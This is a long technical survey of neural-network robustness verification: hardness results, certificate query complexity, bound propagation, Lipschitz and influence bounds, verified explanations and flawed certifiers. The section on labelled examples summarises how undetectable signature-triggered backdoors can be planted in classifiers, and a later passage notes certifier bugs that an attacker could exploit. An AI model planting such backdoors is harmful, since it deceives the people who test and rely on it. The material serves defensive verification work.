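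Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that verification is NP-complete even for networks with narrow layers, with four inputs and at most four neurons per layer. They also study narrow networks applied repeatedly to their own output, as when a neural controller runs in a loop. If the number of rounds is unlimited, it is undecidable whether the output ever reaches a forbidden region, because four real numbers are enough to simulate a Turing machine.

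All these networks are contrived, but verification can stay hard even without finely tuned weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding a little random noise to the weights does not make verification easy in the worst case. Soltanalian encodes a 3-SAT formula with m clauses as a network with one hidden layer. The network's largest output over the unit cube is m/3 if some assignment satisfies every clause, and at most 0.3m if every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. Telling these two kinds of formula apart is NP-hard, and a threshold halfway between the two values leaves a gap of m/60 on either side.

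He then adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. By his bounds, the noise shifts the output by less than 0.01m on average and changes the verdict with probability at most e^(−m/8). So if an exact verifier were fast on average over the noise for every starting network, it would give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP.

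The number of inputs in this construction grows with the formula, so the theorem doesn't settle whether noise helps when d is small. It might help, because the spikes in the clique network rely on large terms cancelling exactly, and noise would disturb that cancellation. Soltanalian also makes no claim about typical trained networks.

### When you can only run the model

Without access to the weights, even a trivial model can be impossible to certify. Suppose a model gives the same answer at every input but one, as the 30-bit AND does, and you don't know which one. Until you query that input, you can't tell the model from a constant function, so a proof takes all 2³⁰ queries. For real-valued features, no finite number of queries is enough without an influence bound, because the exceptional region can be arbitrarily small.

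Work on this problem uses "certificate" in a slightly different sense. A certificate for an input x is a set of features whose values force the output, so every input that agrees with x on those features gets the same output. It is therefore a robustness certificate against an attacker who can change all the other features freely. The certificate complexity of a function is the smallest k such that every input has a certificate of at most k features. Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* that a method that inspects features at random but never makes a mistake must inspect at least k features in the worst case.

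A k-junta has certificate complexity at most k, but a function can have small certificates and still use every feature. For example, suppose ten bits encode a number from 0 to 1,023, and the function outputs whichever of 1,024 further bits has that number. The function depends on all 1,034 bits, but at any input 11 of them determine the output.

In *The Query Complexity of Certification*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) study how many queries it takes to find a certificate of size k when the certificate complexity is at most k. In the table, n is again the number of features, and the last column evaluates the formulas at k = 10 and n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

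| What you can do | Enough | Needed | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query a monotone function, changing one bit at a time | n | order n | 10,000 |
| Query a monotone function anywhere | k⁸ log n, later k log n | k log n | 1.3 billion, later 133 |
| Query an arbitrary function | 2ᵏ·k log n | 2ᵏ + k log n | between 1,157 and 136,000 |
| See random examples of a monotone function | – | 2ᵏ + k log n | at least 1,157 |

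A function is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Suppose f(x) = 1 and you want to know whether some set A of the ones in x is a certificate. You can check this with one query, by setting every other bit to 0. If the output is still 1, it is 1 for all of the exponentially many inputs that agree with x on A, because changing the other bits can only add ones.

This fails for arbitrary functions. Suppose a function outputs 1 only when k unknown features match an unknown pattern. A random query matches the pattern with probability 1 in 2ᵏ, and until one does, every answer is 0 and you learn almost nothing about which features matter. If the function is monotone, the pattern must be all ones, so you can match it by setting every feature to 1. With only random examples, you can't choose that input, so you again need about 2ᵏ examples to expect a match.

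Blanc and colleagues' algorithm for monotone functions repeatedly fixes the feature with the most average influence until the function becomes constant. Its query bound includes a factor of k⁸, so at k = 10 the bound exceeds n, the number of queries the simple one-bit-at-a-time method needs, until there are about three billion features. Gupta and Manoj (2022), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions*, reduce the number of queries to the lower bound, up to a constant factor, with a deterministic binary search.

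Suppose x is eight ones, and f is 1 exactly when bits 3 and 6 are both 1. The first search finds the smallest s for which the output is still 1 when only the first s ones are kept and the rest are set to 0. Here s = 6, so bit 6 must stay. The second search sets bits 7 and 8 to 0, keeps bit 6, and searches the first five ones in the same way, which gives bit 3. Bits 3 and 6 alone produce a 1, so they are the certificate. Each search takes about log₂ n queries and adds one feature.

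For arbitrary functions, an exponential dependence on k is manageable when k = 10. The larger problem is that the method assumes that small certificates exist, which nobody can guarantee for an ordinary trained network. One query confirms a proposed certificate for a monotone function, even without that assumption. For an arbitrary function, confirming one by queries requires trying every setting of the other features, because a single exception would make it wrong.

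### Labelled examples and planted backdoors

Testing a model on a large set of correctly labelled examples has a similar limit. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) examines how many examples are needed to guarantee that any model of a given architecture that fits them is correct on every input. Some functions need only a modest number, but the number can become exponential if the architecture has even slightly more capacity than the function requires.

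The proof picks t input bits and divides the inputs into 2ᵗ blocks, one for each setting of those bits. For each block, it constructs a "deceiver", a model that is correct outside the block and wrong somewhere inside it. The blocks don't overlap, so one example can rule out at most one deceiver, and you need at least 2ᵗ examples, which is about a million for 20 bits. For circuits of threshold gates with at least two layers, one extra gate is enough to build each deceiver. For the simplified transformers in the paper, each deceiver takes one extra attention head and six extra coordinates in the internal representation.

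Since t can be as large as the number of inputs, a model of k bits may need all 2ᵏ examples. Allowing a small fraction of errors reduces this number, but 1% of the inputs to a 30-bit model is still more than ten million.

A model built to deceive could pass the tests. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) show how to build one in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They start with any classifier and add a component that changes the answer if the input contains a valid digital signature. Whoever holds the secret key can alter an input slightly so that it carries a signature, while anyone else would have to forge one. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient tester who only runs the model can find an input where it differs from the original classifier. For one particular training method, they also construct a backdoor that, under a cryptographic assumption,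 is undetectable even to someone who reads the weights.

Someone who reads the weights of the signature-based model may learn that it checks signatures, but still won't have a valid one. An exact verifier would have to find an input that triggers the backdoor, which amounts to forging a signature, so no exact verifier can be fast on all such networks.

Having few features limits these backdoors only if the features also carry few bits. You can find any trigger in 20 binary features with about a million trials, but sixteen 8-bit pixels hold 128 bits, as do two double-precision numbers, which is too many to try exhaustively. But a backdoor that uses only two numbers has to react to changes in their last digits, so the margin must be extremely steep somewhere. A moderate influence bound, proved from the weights, would rule out such a backdoor.

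### Restrictions that avoid these results

With one hidden layer and very few inputs, listing the regions is practical. For three inputs and 100 neurons, the table above gives 166,751 regions.

Deeper networks are manageable to certify if few neurons are unstable, meaning they are on for some inputs in the perturbation set and off for others. With u unstable neurons there are at most 2ᵘ on/off patterns, and each can be checked with one linear program. Twenty unstable neurons give at most about a million patterns, regardless of the number of features or layers. Shrinking the perturbation set never adds unstable neurons and usually removes some, and practical exact verifiers depend heavily on this. The clique network doesn't benefit, since all its neurons are unstable over the box that contains the spikes.

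Monotone margins are easier still to certify. If you know for each feature whether increasing it can only raise or only lower the margin, you also know which corner of an L∞ box has the smallest margin. Evaluating the margin at that corner shows whether the model is robust over the whole box, for any number of features and any model depth.

Certifying robustness against an L0 attacker can stay hard even for a monotone model if you can only query it. For example, a function of 100 bits might output 1 if more than ten bits are 1, and 0 otherwise, except that it may also output 1 for one hidden set of exactly ten ones. At the all-zeros input, an attacker who can change ten bits succeeds only by finding that set among 1.7 × 10¹³ sets of ten bits. Gupta and Manoj use the same functions at the all-ones input to show that finding the shortest certificate can require trying half of all the sets of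 its size. At that input, any 11 ones form a certificate, so the search shortens the certificate by only one feature.

If a two-class model has one input-convex score, robustness is easy to certify for one class and hard for the other. A ReLU network is input-convex, meaning its output is a convex function of the input, if all its weights after the first layer are nonnegative. For one class the margin is convex, and a single linear program finds its minimum over a box. For the other class the margin is the negative of a convex function, so its minimum is at one of the box's 2ᵈ corners. Checking every corner is feasible for 20 retained features at any depth, but not for hundreds. Soltanalian points out that a network that adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges of a graph is convex, and that its maximum over the unit cube is the largest number of edges that can be cut by dividing the nodes into two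 groups, which is NP-hard to compute.

Input-convexity makes influence bounds easier to compute. Froese and colleagues (2026) show how to describe all the slopes of an input-convex network with a compact set of linear inequalities, even when the network has exponentially many regions. Two linear programs per feature then find the largest and smallest slopes along it, which give the tightest influence bound that holds over the whole input space. The same method needs 2ᵈ linear programs to find the largest sum of absolute slopes, which determines the loss over an L∞ box.

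## Finding the features that matter and bounding the rest

The loss formulas above require the influence bounds Lᵢ, which you have to compute from the weights for a real network. A poor method can make the model appear to depend on the wrong feature. The procedure has four steps.

1. Rank the features by some quick measure, such as their gradients.
2. Compute an influence bound for each feature that holds over the whole perturbation set S.
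3. Choose the retained features.
4. Bound the joint effect of the tail, and check that it is smaller than the smallest margin an attacker can reach with the retained features alone.

Any heuristic can produce the ranking, because a bad ranking can't make a false proof succeed. If it puts an influential feature in the tail, the tail loss comes out large and the proof fails. One backward pass through the network gives the slope of the margin along every feature at x. You can also draw random points in S, change one feature at a time, and record how much the margin moves per unit of change. Each measurement is a lower bound on Lᵢ, because Lᵢ has to cover that point too, so sampling can show that a feature is influential but can't show that it isn't.

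It also helps to run an attack before any computationally heavy verification, using PGD to change only the features you plan to retain. If PGD gets the margin below the tail loss, the proof can't work as planned.

### Interval arithmetic and linear bound propagation

A function with two neurons shows how much the method of bounding matters. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 0.1x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 0.1x₂),

with x₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The input to each neuron is at least 0.4, so both neurons stay on and f = 0.2x₂. The true range of f is [−0.2, 0.2], and x₁ has no influence at all. Suppose the margin is 0.3 + f, so that its true minimum is 0.1.

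Interval arithmetic replaces every number in the computation with a lower and an upper limit:

- x₁ + 0.1x₂ lies in [0.5 − 0.1, 1.5 + 0.1] = [0.4, 1.6], and so does x₁ − 0.1x₂.
- ReLU leaves both intervals unchanged, because they are positive.
- The difference lies in [0.4 − 1.6, 1.6 − 0.4] = [−1.2, 1.2].

This range is six times too wide, and the resulting limit on the margin, −0.9, does not prove robustness. The range is too wide because interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, without requiring x₁ to have the same value in both. Reaching −1.2 would require x₁ to be 0.5 in one neuron and 1.5 in the other.

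Multiplying the absolute weights along each path and summing over the paths loses the same information. It gives x₁ an influence bound of 1 + 1 = 2 and x₂ a bound of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so x₁ ranks first with a bound ten times larger, even though it has no influence. Both bounds are sound, and they reproduce the interval result. Since x₁ can move by 0.5 from the middle of its range and x₂ by 1, the loss is 2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2.

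With bounds like these, x₁ is the right feature to retain. If x₂ stays at 0, the margin is 0.3 for every x₁ and the tail loss from x₂ is 0.2, so the proof succeeds. If you retain x₂ instead, the tail loss from x₁ is 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the proof fails. In general, you have to retain a feature with a large bound even if its true influence is small, so tighter bounds save you the work of examining features that don't matter.

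Linear bound propagation is tighter because it keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For a neuron whose input z lies in [l, u]:

- If l ≥ 0, the neuron stays on and both lines are z.
- If u ≤ 0, it stays off and both lines are 0.
- Otherwise the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is αz for any α you like between 0 and 1.

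Interval arithmetic can supply l and u. Substituting the lines backward through the network, layer by layer, gives two linear functions of the features, one bounding f from above and the other from below. You take the worst case over S only after this substitution. In the example, both functions are (x₁ + 0.1x₂) − (x₁ − 0.1x₂) = 0.2x₂. The x₁ terms cancel, so the range is exactly [−0.2, 0.2] and the margin is at least 0.1.

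The cancellation is only partial once a neuron can switch. Let x₁ range over [0, 1] instead. The input to each neuron now lies in [−0.1, 1.1]. The upper line for the added neuron is 0.917(z + 0.1), and z serves as the lower line for the subtracted one, so

f ≤ 0.092 − 0.083x₁ + 0.192x₂,

which reaches 0.283 at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

| Range of x₁ | True range of f | Linear bound propagation | Interval arithmetic |
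| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [0.5, 1.5] | ±0.2 | ±0.2 | ±1.2 |
| [0, 1] | ±0.2 | ±0.283 | ±1.1 |

### Influence bounds from slopes

You get an influence bound for each feature by bounding slopes instead of outputs. The Lipschitz constant of a function on a region is the most its output can change per unit of distance moved within the region. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) surveys the subject for neural networks. For a differentiable function on a convex region, the constant equals the largest gradient length in the region. A ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks, so there you consider all the gradients that occur arbitrarily close to the kink, along with their averages. An influence bound applies the same idea to one feature at a time.

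You can compute the bounds with interval arithmetic in a single backward pass:

- Find limits on every neuron's input over S.
- Give each neuron a slope of 1 if it stays on, 0 if it stays off, and the interval [0, 1] if it might switch.
- Multiply these slopes by the weights, and add up the results from the margin back to the features.
- Take the larger absolute end of the interval for feature i as Lᵢ.

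With x₁ in [0.5, 1.5], both neurons have slope 1, so the slope of f is exactly 1 − 1 = 0 along x₁ and exactly 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 along x₂. With x₁ in [0, 1], each neuron's slope lies in [0, 1], so the slope of f along x₁ lies in [−1, 1] and L₁ = 1. No smaller bound holds, because at x₂ = 1 and x₁ between 0 and 0.1, only one neuron is on and the slope along x₁ is 1.

A faster method doesn't use the region at all. The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of its parts' constants, and ReLU's constant is 1, so a network's constant is at most the product of its layers' operator norms. The operator norm of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. In the example, both layers have an operator norm of √2, so the product is 2. The true constant is about 1.005 over all inputs and 0.2 on the original box. Replacing the first layer's norm with the length of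 a feature's column gives a bound for that feature alone. The bounds are 2 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂, which is the same misleading ranking as before.

Luo and colleagues show that the exact constant is 1/4 for the sigmoid activation function and 1/2 for softmax, while some earlier papers used 1 for both. A constant that is too large is still sound, but using 1 for the sigmoid multiplies the product by an extra factor of four for each sigmoid layer.

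In *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, Muthukumar and Sulam (2022) bound a network's Lipschitz constant near a given input by leaving out neurons that are off and that no small change to the input can switch on. For example, a first-layer neuron with a pre-activation of −0.5 and a weight vector of length 2 stays off for every L2 change smaller than 0.25. Deleting such neurons' rows from the weight matrices and multiplying the norms of the smaller matrices gives the bound. Muthukumar and Sulam report a constant two to three times smaller than the global one in typical settings.

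The smaller constant holds only while the deleted neurons stay off. If the margin is 0.6 and the reduced constant is 2, dividing the margin by the constant gives a radius of 0.3. But if the neuron above is among those deleted, the bound is valid only up to 0.25, so the certified radius is 0.25. Deleting fewer neurons extends the radius within which the bound is valid, but it also raises the constant.

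### Bounding the tail as a group

Adding up individual influence bounds can greatly overstate the combined effect of the tail features. Suppose the margin contains the term −max(t₁, …, t₁₀₀), as it might after a max-pooling layer, and that any of the 100 features could be the largest somewhere in S. Each feature then has an influence bound Lᵢ of 1. Over an L∞ set of radius r, the maximum can rise by at most r, but the sum of the bounds allows a loss of 100r. At any point, only one feature has a slope of 1 and the rest have slopes of 0, so the sum of the Lᵢ adds slopes that never occur together.

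Once you have chosen the tail features, it's worth bounding their combined effect in one computation, for example by propagating linear bounds with all of them allowed to vary at once.

You can run the same procedure on neurons instead of input features. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, apply it to the last hidden layer, where the margin is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. They find lower and upper bounds on each neuron's output over S, then multiply the larger absolute bound by the absolute value of the neuron's weight in the margin. This product bounds the neuron's contribution to the margin, and they rank the neurons by it. Then they drop the weaker half, verify again, and repeat. They do this to interpret an existing proof. Dropping a neuron sets its weights to zero, which changes the network, so a proof for the smaller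 network doesn't automatically hold for the original. It does hold if the smaller network's margin stays above the sum of the bounds on the dropped neurons' contributions.

### How concentrated the influence is

Two numbers are useful for describing how unevenly a model spreads influence over its features. One is the effective number of features from earlier, the squared ratio of the L∞ loss to the L2 loss. The Gini index, familiar from statistics on income inequality, is 0 if all influences are equal and 1 − 1/n if one feature has all the influence. With L₁ as the largest, it is

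G = (n + 1)/n − 2(L₁ + 2L₂ + … + nLₙ) / (n(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)).

| Influence bounds | Number of features | Effective number | Gini index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 3, 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.24 |
| 6, 3, 2 and 9,997 zeros | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.9998 |
| i⁻² | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.999 |
| 1/i | 10,000 | 58 | 0.80 |
| all equal | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

Adding features that the model ignores raises the Gini index from 0.24 to almost 1 but does not change the effective number. The effective number is therefore better for comparing models with different numbers of inputs. Here, there are 58 effective features even with a Gini index of 0.80, which seems to indicate strong concentration.

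You can't tell from either number how many features to retain. Suppose one feature has an influence of 1 and 9,999 others have 0.0001 each. The effective number is 4, the same as for four equal features. Retaining four features would leave no tail if there were only four equal ones, but here it leaves half of the total influence in the tail. Doubling every influence also doubles the loss without changing either measure.

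Effective numbers are also only as reliable as the bounds used to compute them. In the cancellation example, the true influences 0 and 0.2 give an effective number of 1, and the absolute-weight bounds 2 and 0.2 give 1.2. Both values indicate that a single feature dominates, but it is the second feature under the true influences and the first under the bounds.

### Verified explanations

You can also use a verifier to prove directly, without adding up bounds, that the answer won't change while the features in a whole group stay within a distance ε of their original values. Researchers call the remaining features a verified explanation because they determine the answer as long as the others stay in that range. The certificates in the query-complexity results above have the same form, except that they let the other features take any value.

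The basic algorithm goes through the features in some order and keeps a set of invariants, which starts empty. At each feature, it runs the verifier with that feature and all the invariants free to move by up to ε. If the verifier proves robustness, the feature joins the invariants. Otherwise, the feature goes into the explanation and stays fixed from then on.

The result depends on the order. Take the margin

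M = 1 − 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

at the input (0, 0), with both features free to range over [0, 1]. If x₁ comes first, it can vary alone without moving the margin, so it becomes an invariant. With both features free, the margin falls to −2, so x₂ goes into the explanation. In the opposite order, x₁ is the explanation and x₂ the invariant. Both sets are minimal, and with more features the two orders could give sets of quite different sizes.

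This example also shows that a verified explanation is weaker than a robustness certificate for S. The explanation proves only that the tail can't change the answer while the retained features keep their original values. Here x₁ has no effect on the answer when x₂ = 0 but determines it when x₂ = 1. A full certificate requires cutting the ranges of the retained features into cells, as before, and proving in every cell that the answer holds with the tail free to vary.

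*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) speeds up the search with a method called FaVeX. For each feature, FaVeX computes a sound lower bound on the margin when only that feature varies, and it starts with the features that have the highest bounds. It tries large batches of features before single ones and halves a batch when the proof fails. Once a single feature fails, it goes through the rest one at a time, because long runs of invariants have become unlikely. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the point where the previous search ended and changes only the new feature.

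On a network with 100 hidden neurons that classifies traffic signs, going through the features one by one took 688 seconds per image, and halving batches throughout took 477. De Palma and colleagues' method took 30 seconds for sets of the same size, about 287 features. Reusing the case splits from earlier proofs cut the time from 477 seconds to 275, the faster search for counterexamples cut it to 55, and going through the features one at a time after the first failure cut it to 30.

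On MNIST, where images have 784 pixels, the averages were as follows.

| Network | ReLU neurons | ε | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| two small layers | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| two wider layers | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| 3-layer convolutional | tens of thousands | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| 7-layer convolutional | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

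(The small networks' figures are averages over 100 images, but the 3-layer network's cover only ten and the 7-layer network's only three.)

The rows use different values of ε, so they don't show that larger networks depend on more pixels. Some of the 457 pixels may not matter, because each verifier query on the convolutional networks had a 60-second limit, and the standard definition includes a feature in the explanation whenever the verifier times out. Under that definition, the 7-layer network's explanations had 452 pixels and took four hours each, and the verifier found no counterexamples.

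The table's figures for the convolutional networks use a modified definition that leaves unresolved features free to vary in later queries, which enlarges the search space for counterexamples. On the 7-layer network, the search found counterexamples for 207 pixels and left 249 unresolved. Each counterexample shows that the answer can change when the pixel varies together with the invariants and the unresolved pixels, but not that varying the pixel alone could change it.

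The order of the features had a large effect on the size of the explanations. On traffic signs, the 20-neuron network's explanations had 737 features with the ordering from an earlier method, VeriX, and 352 with the best new ordering. Tighter bounds didn't always produce a better ordering. On MNIST, this network's explanations had 71 pixels when features were ordered by interval arithmetic, and 80 when they were ordered by an optimised form of linear bound propagation, which has tighter bounds.

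Halving batches saves time only when few features matter. It cut the time by almost two thirds on the 20-neuron MNIST network, but on the 7-layer network, where more than half of the pixels were in the explanation, it took longer than going through the pixels one by one.

### Certified influence

Unlike a verified explanation, which gives a yes or no for each group of features, certified influence is a number. It is the most the output can change when one feature varies over its whole range and the others stay fixed at any values. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, compute it by giving an exact solver two copies of the network whose inputs may differ only in the feature under study. The solver looks for a pair of inputs whose outputs differ by more than a threshold κ. If no such pair exists, the influence is at most κ, and a binary search over κ tightens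 this bound.

This can be much tighter than multiplying a slope by a distance. In the cancellation example with x₁ in [0, 1], the influence bound on x₁ is 1 per unit, which allows a change of 1 over the whole range. But the slope is nonzero only on a short stretch. With x₂ = 1, f rises from 0.1 to 0.2 as x₁ goes from 0 to 0.1 and then stays flat, so the certified influence is 0.1. For a tail feature, you can use the certified influence in place of Lᵢ|δᵢ|.

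Uddin and colleagues wanted to check edits to a network's internals that are meant to remove one skill and leave another intact. Each skill has its own output, which is positive when the skill is active. A skill is removed if its output is never positive in a given region. They measured how much the input that should no longer matter could still change the output.

| Network | Influence before the edit | Influence after the edit |
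| --- | --- | --- |
| two inputs, separate circuits for the two skills | 22 | less than 0.001 |
| two inputs, entangled circuits | 63 | 10 |
| small transformer | not reported | 0 |

The edit to the entangled network removed the skill. The solver proved that the output never becomes positive in the region, but the input can still change the output by 10. A robustness certificate should retain such a feature because its effect could combine with that of other features.

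The transformer's influence of exactly 0 held over a larger region of noise than the removal itself. But that model is only eight units wide, with a simplified attention mechanism that the solver can represent exactly. The solver took 230 seconds on a model of this width with one attention head, and exceeded its 300-second limit at a width of 12. Those tests used a single copy of the network, and two copies have twice as many neurons.

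For a standard transformer, Uddin and colleagues switched to CROWN, a common form of linear bound propagation, which handled noise in 448 dimensions instead of 48. It certified the removal for noise up to 0.0091, and an attack first succeeded at 0.03. The true limit lies between these values, and the gap between them is the combined slack of the bound and the attack. On a two-input network, CROWN matched the exact answer on every claim.

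### How this step goes wrong

The most common mistake is to use an estimate as a bound. The largest slope found by sampling or gradient search may be smaller than the true maximum. Luo and colleagues use gradient search safely, to check constants they have proved separately.

Uddin and colleagues built a network that shows how far off such an estimate can be. After the edit, the output for the removed skill contains a narrow spike made of three ReLUs, like those in the clique network above. They placed the spike between the points of a grid. The skill appeared to be gone at all 40,401 grid points and 300 random inputs, but the exact solver found an input where it was still active. The certified influence was 0.60, the height of the spike. The output is positive only where the spike exceeds half its height, in a band 0.0006 wide, so the spike's sides have a slope of about 1,000. Its slope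 is zero at every grid point. Any sound bound on the slope computed from the weights would be at least 1,000, which would reveal the problem.

Ordinary training sometimes produces similar cases. Among 160 trained networks with four or five inputs, Uddin and colleagues found three in which an edit passed every test but the solver still found the skill active. None of the 160 networks with two or three inputs had this problem. In the three failures, two million random points all missed the region where the skill remained active.

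Gradients can also be zero at the input you care about, as the slope was at t = 0.5 in the first two-neuron example. In M = 1 − 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), both slopes are zero at (0, 0), but the influence bounds over the box are both 3. If a sound bound is far above the measured gradient, either the bound is loose or the slope is steep somewhere else in S. Running an attack from several random starting points will often show which.

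Using a bound outside the region where it holds can also give a false certificate. In the cancellation example, L₁ is 0 for x₁ in [0.5, 1.5] and 1 for x₁ in [0, 1]. Someone who computed L₁ on the first box and reused it on the second would put x₁ in the tail and wrongly bound its effect at 0. This error can be caught by checking, for each new input and radius, that the neurons assumed to be on or off stay that way throughout S. Bounds that hold for all inputs avoid the problem, but they are looser.

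A correct formula can still give a false certificate if a program evaluates it inexactly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier by Leino and colleagues that multiplies operator norms to get a Lipschitz constant. The certifier computes each norm by power iteration, which starts from a random vector v, repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, where M is the weight matrix, and estimates the norm as the length of Mv divided by the length of v. M stretches no vector by more than its operator norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. Stopping after finitely many steps can therefore make the computed Lipschitz constant too small and the certificate false.

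The first layer of the cancellation example has rows (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and norm √2 ≈ 1.41421. Power iteration from v = (1, 1) gives 1.005 and then 1.41414, which is still slightly too low. From v = (0, 1), it gives 0.141 at every step, a tenth of the true norm, because this vector has no component in the direction that the matrix stretches most. A random start makes this failure unlikely but not impossible.

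Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the operator norm, and repeats this n times. It then computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the operator norm, and takes the square root n times to undo the squaring. For the same matrix, the method gives 1.42127 with no iterations, 1.41425 with one and 1.41421 with two. The program rounds as it goes to keep the numbers manageable, and adds a bound on the rounding error to the result.

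They wrote the certifier in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks proofs about the code, and assumed a few standard facts about matrices. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of 10,000 test images against L2 changes of up to 0.3. The certifier by Leino and colleagues, whose figure does not come with a proof, gave 95.76%. The sound method certified almost as many images here, so power iteration's error was probably small.

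The implementation also had bugs with much larger effects. One, in the step that rescales v during power iteration, affected models with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. This left the scores essentially unchanged but made the computed Lipschitz constants collapse. The certifier then certified 98.42% of the test images as correctly classified and robust to L2 changes of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of these images.

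Another bug caused any input whose scores are all equal to be certified, although its margin is 0. An attacker who knows the weights can look for such an input by gradient descent. Rounding also turned the Lipschitz constants of models with very small weights into 0, so the verified certifier computes with exact fractions.

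## Which real models have the structure and which do not

Certifying a model takes little computation only if influence falls off quickly from one feature to the next, and ordinary training doesn't optimize for that. Some models have this structure because of how people build them. A network with five inputs has no long tail of features with little influence, and a decision tree reads only a few features of any one input. Standard image classifiers spread their influence over nearly all the pixels. There is less evidence on language models, and most of it concerns averages.

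### Models with few inputs, and decision trees

A common test case for exact verifiers is a set of 45 small networks made for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers as input (the distance to another aircraft, the direction to it, its relative heading and the two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. If you retain all five features, the tail is empty, so you don't need influence bounds. This follows from the networks' design and holds in the worst case.

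The networks are still complicated, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. With five inputs, the region-counting formula allows up to 2.4 million pieces per layer, or about 10³⁸ regions in all, though a small perturbation set usually intersects far fewer. Sampling can be unreliable even with few inputs, since random tests failed on three of Uddin and colleagues' networks that had only four or five.

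Tabular data, such as loan applications, often has a few dozen columns. Training a linear model with a penalty on the sum of its absolute weights usually sets many weights to exactly 0, which makes the model a junta on the remaining columns. For other tabular models, you have to compute the influences, and the result depends on the units. Suppose the margin contains 0.00002 × income + 0.01 × age, with income in dollars and age in years. Per unit, age has 500 times the influence of income. But if the attacker may change income by 10,000 dollars and age by 5 years, income can move the margin by 0.2 and age by only 0.05. So feature rankings and effective numbers should use each influence multiplied by the permitted change. In this example, that raises the effective number from 1.004 to 1.47.

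Categorical columns also inflate the feature count. A column with 50 categories usually enters a network as 50 inputs, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. It's better to treat the column as a single feature with 50 possible values, because the attacker can only swap one category for another. Checking every combination of values for three such columns takes 125,000 evaluations, whereas a box around the 150 inputs would include many points that don't correspond to any application.

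Decision trees have the structure locally. A tree of depth 6 tests at most six conditions on any input, such as whether income exceeds 30,000, so at most six features determine its output there. If no permitted change alters the result of any of these tests, the output stays the same. The tree has at most 64 leaves, so you can also find the exact worst case over a box by checking which leaves the box overlaps. The output is flat between thresholds and jumps at them, so slopes don't help and there is no finite bound on influence per unit. The certified influence over a feature's whole range is still finite.

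Most tree models in practical use add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. A model with 500 trees of depth 6 can apply up to 3,000 tests to one input and may use every column. Changing one column affects only the trees that test it, so the model's output can change by at most the sum of those trees' output ranges. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard because a sum of trees can encode a 3-SAT formula. Each clause becomes a small tree that tests the clause's three variables and outputs 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise. The sum can reach the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula.

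### Why image classifiers have so many influential pixels

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) studied how the slopes of a network's training loss depend on the number of input features, d. This loss is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The sum of the absolute slopes (the L1 norm of the gradient) times the attack radius estimates how much a small L∞ attack can raise the loss, but it isn't a bound.

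They start with a single neuron connected to all d inputs. Before training, people set its weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to d, so that signals don't grow or die out from layer to layer. With a variance of 1/d, the average absolute weight is about 0.8/√d, so the d absolute weights sum to about 0.8√d. This sum is 44 for a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 features, and 354 for a 256×256 one.

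Adding layers doesn't change this. The slope of the output along one input is the sum, over all paths through the network, of the product of the weights on each path. Suppose the hidden layers have widths h₁, …, hₗ and each weight has variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron, the usual choice for ReLU networks.

- There are h₁h₂⋯hₗ paths from the input to the output. If each hidden neuron is on half of the time, a fraction 1/2ˡ of these paths are active on average.
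- The product of the weights on a path has variance 2ˡ⁺¹/(d·h₁h₂⋯hₗ).
- Multiplying the number of active paths by this variance gives 2/d, because the widths cancel.

At random initialisation, a typical slope is about √(2/d) for any width and depth. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same scaling for convolutional networks. The L2 norm of the gradient of each class score doesn't depend on d, while the L1 norm grows like √d. The theorems assume that the weights behave like independent random numbers, which is no longer true after training. They also don't cover networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

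Measured against the decay thresholds, this profile is nearly flat. If the slopes are like independent draws from a normal distribution, the effective number of features is about 0.64d, or 1,960 out of 3,072. The L2 loss at a fixed radius doesn't grow with resolution, but the L∞ loss does.

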